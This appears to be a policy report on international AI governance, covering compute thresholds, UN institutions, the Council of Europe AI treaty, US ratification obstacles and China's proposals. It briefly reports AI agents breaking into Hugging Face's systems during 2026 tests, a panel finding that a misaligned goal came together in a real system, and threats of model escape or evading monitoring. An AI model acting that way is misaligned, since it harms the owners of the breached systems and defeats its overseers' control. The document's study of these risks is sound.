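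Treaty advocates noticed the problem at once. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the figures "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. *Plan A*, for instance, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter inferred that covert projects would be easier than the plan had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had written "most" models, and that its strongest ones may well have needed more than 10<sup>26</sup>. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in those models, a compute limit would still have some effect.

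Nesov's point is fair, but it only delays the problem. Negotiators can write a falling threshold into a treaty, as the 2023 letter proposed, and MIRI's cap is already a hundred times lower than 10<sup>26</sup>. But each reduction subjects more ordinary computing to inspection and makes a secret site easier to hide.

There is also no obvious replacement. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that the measure misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and carry out tasks. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but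 scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

Anthropic would instead combine tests of a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and the share of AI research it does itself. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. These are better measures of danger than compute, but they can't be obtained from satellite images or customs records. They require inspectors inside the companies, and rival states would find that far harder to accept than a count of chips.

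This only partly supports the complaint about lost time. A limit on compute would have been easier to enforce in 2023 than it is now, but a treaty that fixed the limit at 10<sup>26</sup> in 2023 would already fail to cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

### What governments set up at the United Nations

While advocates were drafting treaties, governments at the UN set up their own institutions, all of which deal with non-military AI. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks, and the Council of Europe negotiated its AI treaty outside the UN.

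| UN step | Date | Mandate or content | Treaty negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level Advisory Body on AI | October 2023 to September 2024 | Experts advise on options for international governance | None |
| Resolution 78/265, led by the United States | March 2024 | Encourages safe and trustworthy AI that supports development | None |
| Resolution 78/311, led by China | July 2024 | Encourages help for developing countries with AI skills and infrastructure | None |
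| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Created August 2025 | 40 experts assess the evidence without prescribing policy | None |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created August 2025, first met July 2026 | Governments and others discuss AI governance once a year | None |

The General Assembly adopted both 2024 resolutions without a vote. These resolutions are recommendations, so they have similar legal force to the summit declarations, though every UN member had a chance to object.

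In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the advisory body considered an international AI agency, which Guterres had favoured, but did not recommend creating one yet. It said that states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime, it recommended lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments accepted these two in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and created them by consensus in August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

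The UN did consider the idea of an agency. Guterres's own appointees advised against creating one for now, and they did so on the merits. They did not suggest in their report that the summits had made an agency unnecessary, which is some evidence against the displacement claim.

The panel has since described risks that look increasingly like the advisory body's condition for something stronger. In its preliminary report of July 2026, it warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI is clear, according to Xinhua. It then examined the Hugging Face breach. Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reported that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they suggested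 that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. They have no power to turn that into a treaty proposal.

The Global Dialogue is open to every state, unlike the summits. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. The participants met to deliberate, not to negotiate an agreement, but Guterres told them that "any future agreement" must be worthy of global trust and put safety first, especially that of children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

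Their statements also didn't suggest that they were close to asking for such talks. EJIL: Talk! found that many delegations wanted some coordination of rules but offered very little on a forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace or security. They also disagreed on whether to base governance on human rights. The recurring theme was universal access to AI, which the blog's contributors saw as the one on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. The next session will be in New York in May 2027.

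The General Assembly could still open talks on an AI treaty by adopting a resolution, without waiting for a summit host. It did this for cybercrime in December 2019, when a Russian-led proposal passed over American and European opposition, and it adopted the finished convention five years later. A majority can start negotiations over the objections of the United States or China, but it cannot make either country ratify the resulting treaty.

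## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

Many of the governments at the Bletchley summit were already negotiating a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, began preparing it in 2019 and adopted the text on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit.

### A negotiation alongside the summits

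In September 2019, the Council of Europe's executive body, the Committee of Ministers, set up a group to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs what followed, largely from interviews. The group argued for a binding text in December 2020, and a new committee took over in 2022 to negotiate one. The European Commission then slowed the talks until EU governments gave it negotiating instructions in November 2022, so serious negotiations began only in spring 2023.

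That June, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023) reported another delay, which brought the schedule into line with the EU's AI Act. The committee now expected to finish in March or April 2024 and expected ministers to adopt the text in May or June.

| Date | Treaty | Summit series |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Negotiators plan to finish in spring 2024 | Formal preparations for Bletchley have not begun |
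| 1–2 November 2023 | Talks continue | Bletchley |
| 11–14 March 2024 | Final negotiating session | |
| 17 May 2024 | Committee of Ministers adopts the text | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | | Seoul |
| 5 September 2024 | Treaty opens for signature in Vilnius; ten signatories | |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Canada and Japan sign on the 11th | Paris |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies | Three months after New Delhi |

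The negotiators kept to the schedule they had set five months before the Bletchley summit. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024) gives the dates of the last session and the adoption.

Many of the governments involved in the AI summits also took part in the treaty negotiations. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe joined the talks as observers, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. Of the 28 countries that first endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 15 took part in the negotiations, as did the EU. China and India did not. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political texts that inspired the negotiations.

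### What a party has to do

Parties must ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) spells this out in seven principles, including transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, and a set of more practical duties.

Suppose a public authority uses an AI system to decide welfare claims and refuses one. If the system can significantly affect human rights, the government must have measures to ensure that relevant information about it is documented. The claimant must be able to get enough of this information to contest the decision, and must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. The government must also "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a person.

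Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include documentation, monitoring and, "where appropriate", tests before a system's first use. Each party must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. Article 26 requires an independent domestic body to oversee compliance.

Governments can often meet these duties with laws they already have. The treaty typically requires them to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report says that either can be enough. The report also says that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights, and that guidance or other measures without legal force may count towards meeting the duties. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but a government that wanted to do little would cite it as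 support.

### The dispute over companies

The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them by default but let states opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only on AI used by or for public bodies, and proposed letting states opt in to covering other companies. Hoxtell attributes the US position to domestic limits, as Congress had passed no general AI law and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies.

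Canada, Japan, Israel and the United Kingdom backed the American side at various points. As observers, the Americans had no vote, but they could stay out of the treaty. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States and its allies threatened not to sign if the treaty imposed the same obligations on companies, and the talks reached a stalemate in January 2024.

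The threat worked, up to a point. Under Article 3, each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose, and it must declare which of two methods it will use:

- It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to the activities of private actors.
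- It can take "other appropriate measures".

Hoxtell describes this outcome as a victory for the opt-in approach, but it is somewhat stronger than the American proposal of June 2023. Under that proposal, a state that made no declaration would have had no duty concerning private companies. Under the final text, every party has some duty, and its choice is public. However, the Council of Europe accepts that "other appropriate measures" can include voluntary ones, so a government could try to meet a binding obligation by pointing to promises like those that companies made in Seoul.

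By October 2026, only three signatories had made the declaration. The others can still make it when they ratify. Norway and the EU chose direct application, the EU through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

### Security, defence and research

A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. The treaty does not cover national defence, which is also outside the scope of the Council of Europe's statute.

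Hoxtell's interviews suggest that the security exemption came from the EU rather than the United States. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that a state that did not respect human rights, such as China, could not join without accepting limits on its security services. But EU governments had just insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and the Commission had no mandate to include it in the treaty, so the United States gave way. This account relies on a handful of interviews, but it is consistent with the EU's position on the AI Act.

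The treaty also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption matters more for frontier AI, because several of the dangers that worry safety researchers, such as the theft of an unreleased model or an escape during testing, arise at this stage. The exception for testing might cover some of these cases. For instance, a lawyer could argue that the 2026 tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems threatened users' privacy. But a training run that harmed nobody outside the laboratory would probably be exempt, however dangerous the resulting model.

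### What the critics wanted

Before the final session, over 90 civil society organisations asked negotiators to make the treaty cover companies and national security authorities, according to Müller's *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI*. These groups had little chance to argue over the wording. Euractiv reported that the United States had requested and obtained drafting meetings for governments only, because participating countries did not want their positions made public. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend the larger plenary sessions.

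The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2024), was part of the EU delegation but still called the draft a potential "missed opportunity". It thought the draft's general and largely declarative provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently. It also wanted "red lines", or outright bans on some uses of AI, and cited the Council of Europe's protocol against human cloning as a precedent. The final text contains no such ban. In its summary of the treaty, the Council of Europe now uses "red lines" to mean bans that each country may choose to introduce.

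The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. After the adoption, ECNL, which had represented a conference of nongovernmental organisations in the talks, objected in *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) to this double standard, to the security exemption and to vague wording that turned rights into general principles.

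Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) goes too far in calling the security clause a "blanket exemption". Exempted activities must still comply with international human rights law, and the treaty still covers ordinary law enforcement and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. But each government first decides for itself whether an activity concerns national security, and the treaty provides no court that could overrule that decision.

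The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. The treaty uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" 13 times. Defenders can reply that general principles should age better than technical rules, and Hoxtell compares them with the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which has remained relevant for over two decades. This is a reasonable defence of broad principles, but it hardly explains why governments need only "seek to ensure" that people know they are talking to a machine.

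### Nothing on frontier AI

The treaty's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include the most capable models, but the treaty does not mention frontier AI, general-purpose models or catastrophic harm. It sets no risk thresholds and no limits on computing power.

Some general duties could still be relevant to frontier risks. Risk measures must take account of the "severity and probability" of possible effects, and a disaster caused by AI would affect human rights. Parties must exchange information, as appropriate, on significant risks to human rights and democracy, including those that arise in research. In the preamble, they also encourage attention to wider risks, such as those to health and the environment. A government could use these provisions to justify strict rules on frontier AI, but it could also easily claim to comply without adopting any.

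The final treaty contains nothing about the potential for catastrophic harm that governments had recognised at Bletchley, although they had time to add it. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces a draft dated 18 December 2023, over six weeks after the summit, that still had competing options in brackets. The committee's mandate partly explains the omission, because it limited the treaty to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

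Parties could later add a separate instrument on frontier AI, since the preamble allows for supplements on specific issues. Amending the treaty itself would be slow, because every party must accept the change. Bringing in China would be harder still, because a country that took no part in the drafting can join only by invitation, after the treaty enters into force and with the parties' unanimous consent. Some descriptions misleadingly call the treaty open to every state.

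### Signed by many, ratified by one

The treaty was not in force in late October 2026. The 23 October version of the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The signatories were 15 Council of Europe members, the EU, and five non-member countries: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

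Only the EU ratified the treaty. The European Parliament consented in a resolution on 11 March 2026 (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026), and the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

Some websites wrongly report that the treaty is already in force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), as updated in August 2025, gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified the treaty. The Dutch register shows no ratification by any of the three, and France has not signed separately from the EU.

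Under Article 30, five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must consent to be bound before the treaty can enter into force. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period.

If Norway, Switzerland and Japan ratified in the last weeks of 2026 and Ukraine followed on 10 January 2027, the treaty would have five ratifications, including the EU's. Three would be from Council of Europe member states (Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine). The three-month waiting period would end on 10 April 2027, and the treaty would enter into force on 1 May 2027, the first day of the next month.

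The EU counts towards the five consents but not towards the three from member states, because it is not a member state of the Council of Europe. Its 27 countries are members individually, but the EU's ratification does not count as theirs. If Canada had ratified in place of Ukraine on 10 January, there would be five consents but only two from member states, so the three-month period would not start. If Ukraine then ratified on 20 February, the period would end on 20 May and the treaty would enter into force on 1 June.

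If the treaty entered into force on 1 May 2027, that would be almost three years after its adoption and nearly five after the negotiating mandate. The first parties would have until May 2029 to submit their first reports. Until the treaty is in force, signatories' only duty under it is not to defeat its object and purpose. A party can also leave easily, without giving a reason. The notice period follows the same formula, so a party that gave notice on 10 June 2027 would cease to be bound on 1 October.

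### How it compares with the Bletchley text

"The Concept of Legalization" (Abbott et al., 2000) proposes rating international agreements on obligation, precision and delegation. The treaty ranks far above the Bletchley Declaration on obligation but only slightly above it on precision and delegation.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Framework Convention, once in force |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Very low | High: parties "shall" act, though qualifiers soften many duties |
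| Precision | Low | Low for the principles, moderate for remedies and reports |
| Delegation | None | Low: a conference of the parties can make recommendations |
| Frontier AI | A central subject, with "catastrophic" harm | Not mentioned |
| China | Endorsed it | Took no part, and could join only by invitation |

The score for delegation is low because the governments largely supervise each other. Their representatives make up the Conference of the Parties, which discusses how the treaty is working and can recommend how to interpret it. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. Hoxtell expects that national judges could use the treaty's principles when they apply existing human rights law, so courts may give the treaty more force than its low score suggests.

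A person harmed by a government's AI system would get far more from the treaty than from the declaration, but loss of control over a frontier model appears only in the declaration.

### Displacement and the price of binding form

This treaty's history is evidence against a broad version of the displacement claim. Governments prepared for two summits and finished the treaty in the same months. The known delays came from the EU's internal procedures and its AI Act, and the stalemate of January 2024 was about how the treaty should treat companies. Canada and Japan signed during the Paris summit, so the summits did not keep them from the treaty.

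The Council of Europe's treaty is weaker evidence about a treaty on frontier AI. The Council of Europe had begun its work years before Bletchley, with its own staff and mandate. A frontier treaty would have needed a new mandate, and the summits might have competed with efforts to get one. Still, the Council of Europe negotiations count against the argument that governments had no capacity for binding talks in 2023 and 2024.

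Negotiators made concessions to get a binding treaty. They loosened the rules on companies, mainly to keep the support of the United States and its allies, and the United States signed on the first day. It has not ratified the treaty, and the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* had warned that the Senate was unlikely to approve any major new human rights treaty. The negotiators may therefore have weakened the text for a country that never becomes a party.

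The EU could accept the concession because the AI Act would bind companies in its own market anyway. Hoxtell found that European negotiators consciously accepted a more flexible text in return for wider participation. The same concession would do more damage to a treaty on frontier AI, because nearly all the leading frontier developers outside China are private American companies. If the treaty let the United States choose its own measures for companies, Washington would decide the most important limits.

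## Whether the United States would have accepted binding terms

The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty only after negotiators loosened its rules on private companies. Whether the United States could have joined a stricter treaty on frontier AI depends on what the Biden administration wanted in 2023 and 2024, what it could have ratified, and what President Trump could have undone after January 2025.

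### What the Biden administration asked for

In July 2023, seven American AI companies voluntarily committed to the White House to test the security of their models before release, share information on managing risks and invest in cybersecurity, among other things, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The administration meant to spread these commitments abroad. It had already consulted other countries before announcing them, as O'Brien and Miller reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*.

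Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. Section 11 tells the secretary of state to lead efforts towards "a strong international framework" for managing AI's risks and harnessing its benefits. Such a framework could be a treaty, but the order specifically calls for encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments similar to those US companies had made, and for developing "common regulatory and other accountability principles for foreign nations". The second task allows for regulation, though presumably each country would have written its own.

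Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that threats such as AI-designed bioweapons "demand global action" and that the United States would work with allies to "create new rules and norms". She called the companies' commitments "an initial step" because, she said, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit first. She proposed legislation in Congress, and American domestic policy would then serve as a model for other countries. Her plan relied on national laws for binding rules and on norms for international cooperation.

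Two weeks later, Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for digital policy, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Statement for the Record* (Fick, 2023) that the department wanted more companies to make the voluntary commitments. It also wanted to see more adherence to a code of conduct for developers that the G7 group of rich democracies had just issued, and to "internationalize" parts of the executive order. The committee's chairman, Ben Cardin, asked whether Congress should expect the department to establish international guardrails or only to lead by example. According to FedScoop's *State Department officials say they’re trying to set the tone globally*, Fick again pointed to the voluntary commitments, which he said did not constrain innovation. He wanted them to "become the basis of codes and frameworks for governments".

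This is the closest the administration came to describing how company promises could lead to duties for states. Nothing else in Fick's testimony suggests that he meant a treaty, though a framework for governments could be one. Nextgov's *Mitigating AI risks requires global cooperation, officials say* (2024) reported that in July 2024 a State Department official was still describing the goal as international consensus "around a set of norms".

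None of these statements proposes or rejects a treaty on frontier AI. That is weak evidence of what officials thought, since they may have discussed the idea privately and dropped it.

Military AI is a more informative case because the United States could have backed a binding treaty but chose a declaration. Many governments wanted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. In February 2023, the State Department instead proposed a declaration on the military use of AI, which it described as "non-legally binding guidelines", The Washington Times (2023) reported. Harris announced in London that 30 countries had joined. By 13 November, 45 had joined, not including Russia or China, and the text contained ten specific measures, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2024). The administration might have been more flexible on civilian AI, because governments guard their freedom of action most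 closely in defence.

### Sixty-seven votes

If the administration had wanted a treaty, it would have needed Republican votes in the Senate. Article II of the US Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. In late 2023, the Democratic caucus had 51 members, including independents, so even with all their votes, a treaty would have needed at least 16 of the 49 Republicans.

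Absences would have slightly lowered the number of votes needed. If ten Republicans had been absent, 60 votes from the 90 senators present would have been enough, including nine from Republicans. But senators who oppose a treaty have little reason to miss the vote.

Earlier votes show how hard it is to get 16 Republican senators to support a treaty. The last column adds the Republican votes for each treaty to the 51 members of the Democratic caucus in late 2023.

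| Treaty | Senate vote | Republicans in favour | With 51 Democratic caucus votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, on nuclear arms, 2010 | 71–26, approved | 13 | 64, three short |
| Convention on the rights of people with disabilities, 2012 | 61–38, rejected | 8 | 59, eight short |
| Kigali Amendment, on refrigerant gases, 2022 | 69–27, approved | 21 | 72, enough |

New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and provided for inspections, is the closest of these treaties to one that would limit frontier AI. The Senate approved it in 2010 because Democrats held more seats then than in 2012, when the disabilities convention came to a vote. The convention failed even though its supporters argued that American law already met its standards.

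The Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to phase down a group of gases that warm the climate, is the encouraging precedent. It won 21 Republican votes in the Senate 14 months before the Bletchley summit. But Congress had already passed a law in 2020 to phase down the same gases, and American manufacturers wanted the treaty because they sold the replacements. In 2023, several AI companies said they wanted rules too, but Congress had passed no general AI law for a treaty to build on.

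In October 2023, the law firm Covington wrote in *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* that AI had drawn bipartisan interest and support over the past year. That was far short of a willingness to vote for limits that American companies would share with Chinese ones. When Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 to arrange expert talks on AI risk, critics immediately warned that Beijing would not keep its word, according to The Washington Times. Republicans and Democrats agreed more readily on competing with China. At a Senate hearing in 2025, MeriTalk reported, members of both parties wanted to do more to prevent China's rise in AI.

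Time was also short. Biden had less than 15 months left in office when the Bletchley summit ended, and governments would have had to finish and sign a treaty before he could send it to the Senate. The Democratic caucus shrank to 47 in January 2025, so a treaty voted on after that would have needed at least 20 Republican votes. Even after the Senate approves a treaty, the president has to ratify it, and a new president can decline.

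### Agreements that bypass the Senate

The United States makes most of its binding international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote. American lawyers call these executive agreements. Under international law they can bind the country as firmly as a Senate-approved treaty, because the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty does not depend on how a state consents.

One type requires both chambers of Congress to pass a law that authorises or approves the agreement, usually by simple majority. The United States joined its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico this way. For an AI agreement in late 2023, this route would have lowered the number of Republican senators needed from 16 to nine, since it normally takes 60 votes to end debate on a bill in the Senate. But the bill would also have had to pass the House of Representatives, which Republicans controlled.

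Another type of agreement rests on powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing laws. The president cannot use it to impose new duties on private companies without authorisation from Congress.

The Minamata Convention on Mercury, a multilateral treaty that restricts mercury in products, industry and emissions, is a good precedent. The United States was the first country to join, in November 2013. The Obama administration joined without sending the treaty to the Senate, on the grounds that the United States could comply under existing law.

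In a similar agreement on AI, Biden could have promised to share the American safety institute's test results with partner governments, to warn them about serious incidents his government knew of, and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. He and Xi reached an understanding on AI in nuclear command in November 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests using that understanding as a basis for wider talks on military AI.

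President Biden might have promised to keep collecting information from developers. His executive order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and on the results of their safety tests. Whether that law could support a permanent reporting system was open to challenge.

Licences for training runs, mandatory pauses or a cap on computing power would almost certainly have required a new statute. The United States could join the Minamata Convention by executive agreement because Congress had already given the government the powers it needed to regulate mercury, but Congress had granted no comparable powers over frontier models. An executive agreement could therefore have made something like the Bletchley testing arrangement binding on governments, but it could not have imposed the limits that treaty advocates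 wanted. Since developers gave the American institute access voluntarily, the institute could not have promised to share more than they chose to provide.

### What Trump reversed

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later, he signed an order that told officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's (White House, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). He later described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

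Foreign policy changed next, in July 2025, when the administration published its AI Action Plan. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the administration used the plan to support cooperation among like-minded countries but complained that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague "codes of conduct". Biden's diplomats had spent much of their time promoting such a code through the G7. Trump's administration was therefore hostile even to some of the nonbinding work it inherited.

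The White House's July 2025 *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* called for worldwide adoption of American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models". In September 2025, Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

### Whether a binding agreement would have survived

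If Biden had signed a treaty but not ratified it, Trump could easily have kept it from binding the United States by leaving it unratified, as he has with the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

Ratification would have given an AI treaty only limited protection against American withdrawal. The Constitution sets out how the United States joins a treaty but not how it leaves one, and in practice presidents withdraw without asking the Senate. In 1988, the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, by 93 votes to 5. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, citing Russian violations, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. His administration also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. An AI treaty without China would have faced the same objection from the start.

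Exit clauses can affect how quickly a president can withdraw from an agreement. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement by executive agreement in 2016. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would withdraw, but the agreement bars a party from giving notice for the first three years and then requires another year's wait, so the United States did not leave until November 2020. Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The three-year bar had expired by then, so the second exit took one year.

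If a frontier AI agreement had entered into force for the United States on 1 July 2024, a very optimistic date, Trump could have withdrawn the country by late July 2025 under a six-month exit clause, or by late January 2026 under a one-year clause. Under the Paris Agreement's exit clause, he could not have given notice until July 2027, and the agreement would have bound the United States until July 2028, six months before the end of his term.

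But a president who is waiting to leave an agreement can also stop complying with it. Trump said in 2017 that he would immediately cease to implement the Paris Agreement, and no other party could make him resume. A clause that ties the country to an AI agreement for four years would not keep inspectors in American data centres against the president's wishes, though it would let other governments complain that the United States was breaking the law and make it easy for a later president to return.

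Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in November 2023 that nothing Xi told Biden would be "binding on the next two presidents", and that this "is why you need laws". He was arguing for a bill, backed by four House Republicans, to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but his reasoning also applies to frontier AI. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, but only Congress can repeal a statute. If an agreement had come with a law on testing or reporting, that law could have remained in force after the United States left the agreement.

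Congress can also try to stop a president from leaving a treaty. In December 2023, it barred any withdrawal from NATO without either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a new law. It could have protected an AI treaty in the same way, though no court has ruled on whether such a restriction binds the president. Congress had earlier required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over other members' territory, but Trump gave notice to leave in 2020 without meeting that condition.

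Trump has kept the United States in some of the agreements he inherited, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most other countries forgo nuclear weapons while the United States keeps its own. An AI agreement that preserved an American lead would probably have had the best chance of keeping American support, but rivals would have had the least reason to sign it.

### American policy in late 2026

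The administration has since hardened its public position but become somewhat more flexible in practice. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he told the same audience that the government was discussing coordination with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, Nextgov reported. It had not yet decided how far to go, he said. Later that month, Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which urged governments not to approach AI mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

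At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would watch the technology through the Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Before the meeting, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China joined them (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were due to give the Security Council nearly the opposite message to Trump's the next day. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in wanting AI development to accelerate without government ground rules.

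Four days after the speech, Washington and Beijing announced plans for a channel to handle AI incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two countries would also share testing methods. Yet on 19 November, at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle" AI. In the same speech, he called AI "almost completely good" but said governments had to manage its "bad elements" very carefully, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

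These positions are compatible. The administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and Brookings took the endorsement as a possible sign of openness to voluntary cooperation. An incident channel puts no limits on American developers. Trump objects both to international bodies and to limits on the industry. A direct agreement with China would avoid the first objection, but not the second if it slowed American companies.

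### How far a path existed

The argument that the United States would have accepted binding terms is strongest for a modest agreement. In 2023, the leaders of OpenAI were asking for an international authority, Congress was interested in AI, and Harris and Fick both described voluntary commitments as a beginning. The Kigali vote had just shown that enough Republicans would support a treaty that industry wanted. The administration signed the Council of Europe's treaty, so it had no objection in principle to binding texts on AI. It also had willing partners in the Bletchley testing arrangement. It could have turned that arrangement into an executive agreement, with a duty to share results and report incidents, without a Senate vote or China's consent. An agreement with a long notice period for withdrawal might still bind the United States.

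But the administration never showed that it wanted even that much. Fick told senators that the country could not risk restricting its competitive advantage, and that it should respond to rivals who broke international norms by denying them advanced chips. According to The Washington Times, he also said that controlling access to AI and other software was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible", and harder than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. An official who believes this has little reason to spend 15 months negotiating a treaty that depends on such control.

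The case that the United States would have refused is much stronger for a treaty with risk thresholds and outside verification. Biden would have had to change his own policy, get Congress to regulate an industry it had not yet regulated, and win the votes of at least 16 Republican senators in an election year. Trump could then have begun to withdraw as soon as the exit clause allowed. Better diplomacy at Bletchley could have influenced Biden's policy, but would have done little about the other obstacles.

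## Whether China would have accepted binding terms, and its talks with the United States

In its official statements in late 2023, China was more open to international AI rules than the United States was. It supported discussing a new AI institution under the United Nations, which went further than anything Harris or Fick proposed that autumn. But it attached conditions about sovereignty and access to technology, and it did not offer to limit its own developers.

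### China's own proposals

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, at a Beijing forum for partners in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In it, China supports talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI, wants developing countries to have a stronger voice, and favours testing AI according to its level of risk. China also says developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi was still using almost the same words three years later.

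The initiative is a statement of principles, far from a draft treaty. China suggested no risk threshold, no powers for the institution and no date for negotiations. It wanted rules to develop gradually and by consensus, so any large state could block a limit it disliked. The initiative also strongly emphasized sovereignty. It said that companies that supply AI abroad should obey local law, and that no one should use AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social order. China has obvious reasons to want such a rule because it censors its own internet.

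The UN suits China because every state has a seat there, many developing countries share China's interest in access to technology, and no single host decides who attends or writes the first draft. In 2024, China and the United States co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI.

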